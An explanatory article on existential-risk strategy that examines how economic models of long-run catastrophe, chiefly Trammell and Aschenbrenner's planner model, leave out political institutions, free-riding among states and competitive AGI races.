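# Political institutions and international coordination in long-run existential-risk strategy

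## What is existential-risk strategy, and what counts as a political institution?

Existential-risk strategy is the study of what people should do now so that humanity survives, and keeps its prospects, over centuries. The dangers include nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Asteroids and supervolcanoes also count, but they add little to the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes carry a risk below one in 870,000 per year. Nearly all the worry is therefore about human-made dangers, which depend on what governments, armies, firms and laboratories do.

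Much of the theory, however, is about what "humanity" ought to choose, or what a planner (an imagined single decision-maker for a whole society or the world) would choose. It is an open question whether such theory can guide actual governments, which have to consider voters, budgets and rivals.

### Catastrophe, hazard rate and cumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second category covers cases in which people survive but cannot recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Extinction therefore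 counts as an existential catastrophe only if it happens early.

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. (Insurers use the same idea: the chance of dying at ninety applies only to people who reach ninety.) Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate at time *t* as δ<sub>t</sub>, so that the probability of surviving from now until time *t* is

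S<sub>t</sub> = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ<sub>s</sub> ds).

This is the continuous version of multiplying together the chances of getting through each year. Cumulative risk is the same integral with no end date. It can be larger than 1 because it is a sum, not a probability. Humanity's chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e<sup>−X</sup> if cumulative risk is a finite number *X*, and zero if it is infinite.

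The best-known estimate to use in this formula is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving ten centuries in a row would be (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 16%, so the risk over 1,000 years would be about 84%. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) gives the same figure and calls it extinction risk, which is slightly loose because Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that leave survivors. One in six per century is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 0.18% per year, some 1,600 times the upper bound for natural causes.

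Ord's one-in-six estimate deserves little weight as a measurement, because the event can happen only once and there are no past cases to score the forecast against. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord describes his estimates for the separate dangers (one in ten for unaligned AI, one in thirty for pandemics, one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change) as best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. He adds that none of them has changed much since the book. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited the one-in-six figure in a speech in Melbourne.

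Other forecasters give lower estimates than Ord. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, in which two groups put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and 6%. These figures leave out catastrophes short of extinction and cover less than a full century, so they are not strictly comparable with Ord's. If they are treated as constant rates per century, the risk over 1,000 years is about 10% and 46%. A lower constant rate only postpones the catastrophe. Even at 1% per century, humanity's chance of survival falls below 50% after about 6,900 years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years the species has already existed.

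### The time of perils

A long future therefore requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. If risk starts at one in six per century, a hazard rate of about 0.18, and the rate halves every century, the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 + …, or about 0.36. Humanity then has a 69% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the rate instead falls to a half of its starting level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, it still approaches zero, but catastrophe is eventually certain because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

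The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level for good. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilizations on many planets gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit its use while others perish. As Jebari and Adler note, few people dispute that the risk is higher now than it was for most of history. The controversial claim is that it will drop drastically within a few centuries and stay low. A long future depends on that claim being true, but this isn't evidence for it.

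Much moral argument also depends on it. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), examines what he calls the astronomical value thesis, that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. The reasoning is that a catastrophe would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise have lived, an enormous number of people. Jebari and Adler quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold 10<sup>23</sup> human beings.

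Thorstad shows that, without a time of perils, high risk today does not strengthen this reasoning. Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value *v* and that the risk per century is constant at *r*. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *fr*. The action is therefore worth *fr* times *v*/*r*, which is *fv*. The risk *r* cancels because a higher risk makes the cut bigger and the expected future it protects shorter, in exact proportion. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century of human life, which is large but not astronomical.

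The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the same cut of one tenth is worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value drops back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on the danger being short and the safety afterwards being nearly complete. Political institutions are one candidate for bringing about that safety.

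### What counts as a political institution

A political institution is a lasting set of rules, together with the bodies that apply them, that shapes who makes decisions and what they gain or lose by making them.

Within a country, the obvious examples are elections, legislatures and government agencies. Elections determine who holds office and for how long, which affects the problems officeholders have reason to work on. A minister who faces the voters in three years gains little from a precaution whose benefits arrive in thirty. Thorstad lists short election cycles among the obstacles to long-term policy, and also lists partial remedies that some governments have tried, such as commissioners charged with protecting future generations. Legislatures make laws and control government spending. Agencies hold the staff and expertise, and they can decay even if no one abolishes them. The World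 Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control disappointed Ord during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he reports one hypothesis that both had the necessary skills a generation earlier but lost them through disuse.

Political institutions between countries are treaties, organizations and norms. A treaty is a set of written obligations that states accept, like New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. An organization, such as the World Health Organization, has its own staff, budget and procedures. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, such as the expectation that no state will use nuclear weapons. Norms are a borderline case because there is often no separate body to apply them. Governments apply them to one another by protesting, isolating violators or refusing to cooperate.

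Not everything political is an institution. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern. Such a statement has no body to apply it and changes few incentives. The national AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States launched around the same time are closer to the definition, provided they last. A series of summits could also become an institution if governments came to expect one another to attend and report on what they had done.

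### Anarchy, public goods and free-riding

Anarchy, in international relations, is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. States can still deal with each other in an orderly way under anarchy. Aircraft routinely cross borders, and most governments pay their debts. But when a state breaks an arms treaty, the other parties can only protest, retaliate or withdraw, because they have no court that can seize its assets as it could a company's for breach of contract. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, but it relies on member states to carry out its decisions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five states, which also have the largest nuclear arsenals, are therefore the hardest to compel.

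A global public good benefits every country, whether or not it paid. Lower extinction risk is close to a pure example, because no country can survive human extinction. But whoever pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's population could run a safety programme that would cost it $1 billion and bring the world $10 billion in benefits. If the benefits are spread evenly, the country gets back $0.5 billion, so a government that counts only its own citizens will turn the programme down. Future generations would also benefit but cannot contribute. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website, Leigh (2026) gives both problems as reasons why markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk.

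Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Imagine twenty countries like the one above, each able to run such a programme. If all of them pay, each spends $1 billion and receives $10 billion. But any one of them could do better by dropping out, saving $1 billion and losing only $0.5 billion. Every government can see this, so it is quite possible that none pays and all end up worse off than if all had paid, even though none is malicious or badly informed. Within a country the usual solution is a tax, but under anarchy there is no one to collect it. Jebari and Adler give the real example of greenhouse gases, where some countries are unwilling to invest much in cutting emissions because their own cuts could not change the outcome.

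### Three schools of international relations

Scholars disagree about how far states can escape these problems, and three schools of thought recur in the debate.

Realists think anarchy makes states put security and survival first. A state that cannot count on anyone's protection has to worry about its rivals' strength, so most realists think agreements last only while they suit powerful states.

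Liberal institutionalism is a branch of liberalism, the wider view that governments' behaviour depends heavily on national institutions such as democracy and on international ones such as trade and international organizations. Liberal institutionalists accept that there is no world government, but argue that organizations and treaties can still make cooperation worthwhile by showing who is keeping an agreement and by giving states a reason to protect their reputations.

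Constructivists hold that ideas that people develop together, such as honour or recognition, shape what states want. A government may give up a weapon it could afford and might find useful because it has come to see such weapons as unfit for a respectable state. But ideas about honour have also started wars.

### What the dispute is about

Some theorists think that technology and wealth determine long-run risk and that institutions will follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the leading example, use a model of a planner who trades consumption against safety to argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They allow that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. On this view, bad institutions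 mainly cause delays or errors in a process that wealth and technology drive.

Others think institutions determine how people use technology and wealth. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft of the same work, objected that fear of conquest can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. The Cold War fits this objection fairly well. Jebari and Adler describe a Soviet programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and an accidental release of anthrax spores in 1979. But they also cite recklessness in the nuclear programme of the much richer United States. They expect global institutions, if any emerge, to reduce extinction risk significantly, though perhaps not to zero. Ord also thinks lasting safety will require international norms, then treaties and governance, built up over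 decades.

One can believe in institutions without hoping that they will end risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critique of existential-risk thinking, draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that people are always a danger to one another and can live with that danger only through durable public institutions. On this account, trying to eliminate the danger permanently is itself dangerous.

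The disagreement is partly about facts. If wealth and technology matter more than institutions, societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, even under very different political arrangements. If institutions matter more, equally rich societies should differ greatly in how much they spend on safety, and rivals should keep building dangerous things as they prosper. Covid-19 gives a small test. Laboratories produced several vaccines within a year, although experts had expected the first to take at least two. Vaccine hoarding followed, and Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wealth automatically brings safety, because Covid-19 was never an existential risk and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about societies that may be far richer than any today.

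## What do economic models of long-run risk assume about who decides?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the most developed argument that wealth will bring safety, has a single planner who sets safety policy for the whole world. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone in 2019. In the early versions, inventors could choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains. In the December 2024 version, the source of the formulas and simulation below, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that technology grows at a constant rate and ask what the planner would do about the danger.

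### The planner's choice

The level of technology, *A*, is also the most that society could consume if it took no precautions. It grows at rate *g*. The planner chooses *x*, a fraction between 0 and 1, and society then consumes *C* = *Ax*. Society gives up the remaining share, 1 − *x*, for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The hazard rate is

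δ = δ̄ · A<sup>α</sup> · x<sup>β</sup>,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α determines how much more dangerous technology makes the world if policy stays the same. If α is 1, doubling *A* doubles the hazard. The exponent β determines how much safety a sacrifice buys. If β is 2, halving consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices of consumption reduce risk the most. They also require β to be greater than α. Replacing *x* with *C*/*A* turns the hazard rate into δ̄C<sup>β</sup>/A<sup>β−α</sup>, which falls as technology advances if consumption stays fixed. A society can therefore always become safer without consuming less, by putting all its new capacity into safety. If β were no greater than α, the only way to keep lowering the hazard would be to let consumption shrink towards zero,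 which they count as another way of destroying civilization. The model thus excludes by assumption any technology that a society could not make safe while maintaining its consumption.

The planner chooses *x* at every date to maximize

∫₀<sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρt</sup> S<sub>t</sub> u(C<sub>t</sub>) dt.

This is the utility of consumption at each date, *u*(*C*), multiplied by the probability *S* that humanity still exists then and discounted at rate ρ. The utility function is *u*(*C*) = (C<sup>1−γ</sup> − 1)/(1 − γ), or log *C* if γ is 1. The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles gets only about a third as much utility from an extra dollar as before. If γ is above 1, utility can't exceed a fixed ceiling, however high consumption is. Being dead has a utility of zero.

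Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not depend on a planner who cares much about people centuries from now. Their model allows almost any discount rate, including those that economists use for ordinary policy, which makes it more realistic than it may first appear.

### Why the hazard rises and then falls

Suppose the planner gives up 1% of consumption. Utility falls by an amount proportional to C<sup>1−γ</sup>. The hazard falls by about β percent, which is worth βδ*v* on the same scale. Here *v* is the value of civilization, meaning the expected discounted utility of the whole future, given that humanity has survived so far.

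Early on, people are poor, so giving up consumption hurts them more than it will later. The hazard is also low, and the future is worth less than it will be later. The cost of lowering *x* therefore exceeds the benefit, so the planner leaves *x* at 1 and the hazard grows at rate α*g*. If γ is above 1, growth lowers the cost and raises the benefit until they are equal, at a date Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *t*\*. From then on, the planner lowers *x* just enough to keep them equal.

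In the long run *v* stops growing, because utility has a ceiling. Consumption continues to grow, so C<sup>1−γ</sup> continues to shrink, and the hazard has to shrink with it. The result is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rises and then falls as technology advances. (The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a similar curve for inequality.)

Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, in which case the hazard eventually falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future keeps growing but so does the appeal of extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. In all three cases the planner's policy is optimal by the planner's own standard, even though a planner with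 γ of 1 or less knowingly follows a path on which catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. This evidence is about how people value consumption and does not show that governments set safety policy accordingly.

### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, *g* = 0.02, α = 1 and β = 2. Year 0 can be read as 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 as 2024. The hazard is about 0.1% per year in year 75 and starts to fall at about year 100. The probability of surviving forever from year 75 is about 65%.

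The values of ρ, γ and *g* are central estimates from macroeconomics, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard parameters to match an often-cited figure of 0.1% for today's hazard and to put the turning point at about year 100. The simulation's results are therefore not forecasts, and the date of the turning point is not evidence that the danger will soon pass.

The formulas give a peak hazard of about 0.18% per year under the planner's choices, close to the rate that Ord's one-in-six estimate implies. By year 200, or 2149, the hazard is back to roughly today's level, and society is giving up about 70% of what it could consume. People are still about three and a half times as rich as now because technology has advanced. The hazard then takes more than 150 years to halve. Over nine tenths of the cumulative risk from today onwards comes after the peak, so the 65% depends on the planner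 continuing to choose correctly for centuries.

In the simulation, society also gives up nothing for safety before about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this is unappealing. Real societies already make some sacrifices. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, and this leaves out consumption lost to regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small change to the hazard function would allow early sacrifices without affecting the long run.

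### Why faster progress looks safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate cumulative risk by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over time:

X = ∫ δ(A<sub>t</sub>) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level *A*. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. Suppose that society takes 50 years to get through a range of technologies with a hazard of 0.2% per year. This adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If progress is twice as fast, society gets through in 25 years and adds only 0.05. It encounters the same technologies in the same order, but it is exposed to each for less time.

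In the limiting case, a sudden leap, the simulation advances technology by ten years in year 75. Technology rises by 22%, and the hazard immediately rises by the same proportion. The probability of survival still increases by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips the risk of the ten years it jumps over, about 0.011, and every later danger arrives ten years early but otherwise unchanged. People at the time would see the hazard rise, so the leap would look like a mistake to them. The gain is small for a decade of progress, and a targeted safety measure could easily be worth more.

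Stagnation, by contrast, holds the hazard constant, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The annual danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. But with the simulation's parameters, survival is possible as long as technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so growth need not stay exponential and its annual rate can decline towards zero.

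Assuming that a planner sets policy strengthens the case for faster growth. Once society has begun making sacrifices for safety, the prospect of faster growth makes the future more valuable and so justifies more caution now. Making society permanently 10% richer also has roughly the same effect on safety policy as cutting the planner's discount rate by a tenth.

These conclusions hold only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If faster technology doesn't also speed up improvements in safeguards, it can raise cumulative risk, even enough to make survival impossible.

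### When the danger lies in the development

The argument so far is about state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are dangerous every year they exist. Transition risk is the danger of developing something new, such as an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict until it runs. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls these state hazard and step hazard, a distinction that goes back to Bostrom. A pause in AI development stops transition risk while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous.

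The economist Charles Jones has built models in which all the danger comes from development. In an earlier one, from 2016, each advance is like a round of Russian roulette. Making the same number of advances faster or slower doesn't change the total risk, but stopping sooner reduces it.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Using an advanced AI for *T* years raises consumption by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>, and humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>. Jones treats this as a single decision. The planner picks *T*, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. The best choice is to continue until a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If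 AI raises growth to 10% per year and carries a risk of 1% per year, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner should go ahead for a while. The results depend heavily on γ:

| Annual risk δ | γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

At a risk of 2% per year, *g*/δ is only 5, so life is already too valuable to risk and the planner should stop at once. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are made up, so the table shows how sensitive the decision is to the risk but doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is. He also finds that much larger risks can be worth taking, even for planners with high γ, if AI extends people's lives as well as making them richer, because the gain, like the loss, is then measured in years of life.

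Total risk here depends on the level of consumption the planner chooses to reach, and speed makes no difference to it. If the AI works twice as fast, *g* and δ both double, so the planner reaches the same level of consumption in half the time at the same total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by adding a factor Ȧ<sup>ζ</sup>, which makes the hazard also depend on the speed of progress. If ζ is 1 and policy does not respond, doubling the speed doubles the annual hazard and halves the number of years, as in Jones's models. If ζ is above 1, faster progress increases the total risk. But if an optimal planner has already begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ.

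That generous threshold comes partly from the model's convenient assumption that a sacrifice reduces the danger of every experiment under way at the time. Making two experiments safe can therefore take less sacrifice if they run at once than if they run one after the other. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories there are, but wrong for protective equipment, which each laboratory needs separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the problem and do not claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

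In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimizes risk, rather than whether acceleration lowers it. They criticize earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe; in Jones's model, choosing *T* = 0 removes all risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary, quotes a passage in which they accept that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero if existing technology carries any risk.

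The conclusion that the safest growth rate is above zero is a weak one. Permanent stagnation with any state risk means certain catastrophe, so any growth rate that leaves some chance of survival is better. It does not follow that growth should be faster than it is today, or that a pause of a few years would be a mistake. The claim that the safest rate may easily be high is more relevant to policy, but it depends on parameters that nobody has measured. Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) gives a cautious reading of a further revision from January 2026, in which faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

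### Where politics disappears

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has one set of preferences, which they suggest interpreting as those of a representative household. In the model, nobody disputes the size of the hazard or the value of γ, and the planner's choice of *x* takes effect immediately. By 2149 in the simulation, people are giving up about 70% of what they could consume, while the hazard is no lower than today's, and they give up even more after that. A real government and each of its successors would have to persuade or force voters to accept this.

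The model also has no rival states. The simulation starts when two superpowers became able to destroy each other, yet one planner decides for both. Separate countries matter only in a footnote on calibration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the value of a year of life in year 75 at four times annual consumption, although an American estimate for 2019 was about five. They explain that economic growth since then calls for a higher figure, but that they are considering optimal policy across all countries advanced enough to deploy existentially dangerous technology, which calls for a lower one. The differences between these countries therefore only adjust an average. The hazard depends on a single *x* for all of them, so one country can't undo another's restraint.

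Jones's model also has one decision-maker, but he points out that rich and poor people would want different things. Under his formula for γ = 2, if AI carries a risk of 1% per year and raises everyone's consumption at the same 10% rate, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would want to use it for about 11 years, accepting a total risk of about 11%. Someone who consumes $40,000 would want to use it for 4.5 years, and someone who consumes $80,000 would want to stop immediately. They can't each have their own choice, because a catastrophe would kill all of them. The table above gives the average American's answer. Jones does not address the political question of how a society or the world would settle on one answer.

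Economists routinely use a planner to show what good policy could achieve, and therefore how much is lost under bad policy. It would be a mistake to read the planner's behaviour as a prediction of what governments will do as they get richer.

More recent work on AI still tends to assume a single decision-maker. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers futures ranging from explosive growth to extinction. Leigh reports that in some versions the representative agent would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, but no such agent exists to make that choice. Gan models a regulator who limits both the monthly risk from a leading AI laboratory and the delay to its progress. Gan limits the delay, to 12 months in the main scenario, because a rival might catch up. But the rival is, in Gan's words, "outside the model", so it cannot speed up when the leader slows down,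 or agree to slow down as well.

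## Can a theory that leaves out institutions guide policy?

A government adviser could use Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model in three ways. The adviser could treat it as a best-case bound, assuming real governments will do no better than an ideal planner. The adviser could also use it as evidence that faster growth lowers the risk of catastrophe, or to estimate the size of that effect. In the simulation, a ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of survival by 0.7 percentage points. These uses depend on different assumptions, so the adviser can accept some and reject others.

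Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mostly interested in the direction. They conclude that even people who care only about existential risk should often welcome technological advances, and should support safety measures today only if those measures are well targeted and slow general technological progress only a little. This advice is for people who live under actual governments, though the theory behind it leaves out institutions.

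### The planner as a best case

Even using the model only to set a bound requires care, because the planner maximizes utility rather than the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the policy that maximizes utility in their model never exactly matches the one that minimizes risk. A more patient or more frightened society could give up more consumption than the planner does, which would raise its chance of survival above 65%. If γ is 1 or less, the planner follows a path to certain catastrophe, although a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety could survive.

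The 65% is therefore a ceiling only for governments that do less than the planner would, which is probably true of most. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that the policy response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that society can always make its technology safer without consuming less. If that is false, the true ceiling is lower.

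Nobody can calculate how far below the ceiling real governments fall without some model of those governments.

### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that policy strengthens the case for growth, but they acknowledge that this depends mainly on safety policy being optimal, or at least becoming so eventually. Otherwise, the benefit of faster growth may shrink or even reverse. They write that a slowdown can lower cumulative risk only if there is "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the extra safety that growth brings.

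They set the bar so high because, if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can help and can't do lasting harm. An adviser could then recommend growth without knowing anything about governments.

The argument can fail if part of what keeps people safe does not speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample:

δ<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub>, with x<sub>t</sub> = (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>.

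Here *x* is no longer the planner's choice. It is an index of policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, whatever happens to technology, and a lower *x* means less danger. Let technology grow as A<sub>t</sub> = (1 + t)<sup>k</sup>. Cumulative risk is then

∫₀<sup>∞</sup> (1 + t)<sup>k−2</sup> dt,

which is 1/(1 − k) if *k* is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With no growth at all (*k* = 0), cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. At *k* = 0.5 the chance is 14%, at *k* = 0.9 it is below 1 in 20,000, and from *k* = 1 upwards it is zero. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. Stagnation, which means certain catastrophe in the planner's model, is the safest of these paths. People on a fast path might not even notice the problem. If *k* is 1.5, the hazard falls every year, but too slowly for survival.

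Some real safeguards plausibly depend on the passage of time. Money and technology can speed up the development of a vaccine or a sensor, but they may do much less to speed up trust between two hostile governments, which takes years of kept promises. Ord expects norms, treaties and governance to take decades to build, which suggests that a good part of lasting safety also depends on time.

The counterexample is extreme because *x* does not depend on technology at all. If *x* also fell in inverse proportion to *A*, the two would cancel and the speed of growth would make no difference. If it fell faster, growth would reduce risk again. So the direction of the effect depends on how strongly safeguards respond to wealth and technology, which we probably can't learn without studying the institutions that provide those safeguards.

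The result also has a more practical limit, since it covers only faster movement along a given path of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that subsidizing risky technologies that nobody would otherwise have invented, or bringing them forward without the technologies that reduce risk, does not necessarily lower cumulative risk. Governments mostly face these narrower decisions, such as whether to fund chip factories or vaccine research, and none of them can speed up everything at once.

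### Twenty governments instead of one

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not model separate states, but adding some to their equations is fairly easy. The following illustrative calculation builds on those equations but is not one of their results.

Suppose *n* equal states with the same technology and preferences replace the planner. Each state chooses its own *x*, and the hazard depends on the average. If one state gives up 1% of its consumption, the average falls by only 1/*n* of 1%, so the state bears the whole loss but lowers the shared hazard by only 1/*n* of what joint restraint would achieve. The planner weighs the lost utility against a benefit of βδ*v*, while each separate government weighs the same loss against βδ*v*/*n*.

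For simplicity, hold the value of the future, *v*, fixed. A government then starts to make sacrifices when

A<sup>α+γ−1</sup> = n/(δ̄βv).

With the simulation's values, α + γ − 1 is 1.5 and technology grows at 2% per year, so restraint begins ln(*n*)/0.03 years later than under the planner. For 20 states that is about 100 years, during which the hazard keeps growing. Once restraint has begun, each state's *x* is n<sup>0.4</sup> times the planner's on the same date. The hazard depends on the square of *x*, so it is n<sup>0.8</sup> times as high.

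| Separate states | Restraint begins | Peak hazard per year | Hazard compared with the planner's on the same date | Chance of survival from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | 2049 | 0.18% | 1 | 65% |
| 3 | about 2086 | 0.37% | 2.4 times | 38% |
| 20 | about 2149 | 1.3% | 11 times | 3% |

The survival figures assume that the hazard follows the same course after its peak as it does under the planner, but from a higher starting point. A cruder method, in which the hazard falls at exactly its long-run rate of 0.4% per year after the peak, gives 62%, 35% and 2%. Holding *v* fixed somewhat overstates survival for the group of twenty, because a future with a hazard above 1% per year is worth less, so each government would have less reason to protect it and would start even later.

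The hazard still rises and then falls at the same long-run rate, because dividing the benefit by a constant only delays the point at which growing wealth makes sacrifices worthwhile. Faster growth also still helps. A ten-year leap in 2024 removes about 0.011 of cumulative risk, but with twenty states this raises the chance of survival by only about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.7. Going from twenty separate decision-makers to three raises that chance by about 35 points. On these numbers, a policy failure can be ruinous without changing the direction of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result.

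Real states are unequal and can form coalitions, so *n* is better understood as the number of blocs that decide separately. That number grows if technology keeps giving more actors the means of mass destruction. In this example, growth of 0.5% per year, which doubles *n* about every 140 years, is enough to cancel the long-run fall in the hazard. If that growth continued forever, catastrophe would be certain. A fixed number of free-riders doesn't change the shape of the curve, but a steadily increasing number can.

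The planner's figures are uncertain even before anyone adds other states to the model. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would cut that decade's risk from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world would give up about 0.06% of its consumption to remove more than 5% of the risk. This implies that β is at least 87, but the simulation uses 2, at which the same sacrifice would remove only about 0.13% of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to support their assumption that the first sacrifices achieve the most, and they do not claim that β is the same at every level of sacrifice. But anyone estimating how much a given budget would reduce risk has to choose a value of β from this wide range.

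### When rivals race

A free-riding government does too little about a danger but gains nothing by making it worse. In a race, the side that holds back may also lose a prize to its rival. Two recent models apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do practically all human intellectual work.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous it is changes sign at that critical size. This is a more serious problem for the wealth argument than free-riding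 is, because whether more resources make AGI more or less dangerous depends on the structure of the market. In the model, consolidation, limits on resources, devices that commit firms to caution, and a cautious public competitor can each improve matters in some circumstances.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why two states might race to deploy AGI even when the leader's expected payoff is negative. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gains *V* while the follower gets nothing. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe, and each state loses *D*. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is greater than *I*. *D* does not affect this comparison because both states lose it, whichever of them caused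 the catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds 12.5. But the leader can expect to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds 37.5, and a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until it exceeded 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys despite expecting to lose by it. If *D* rises to 1,000, the higher thresholds become 262.5 and 512.5 but the lowest stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike also avoids the war, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious.

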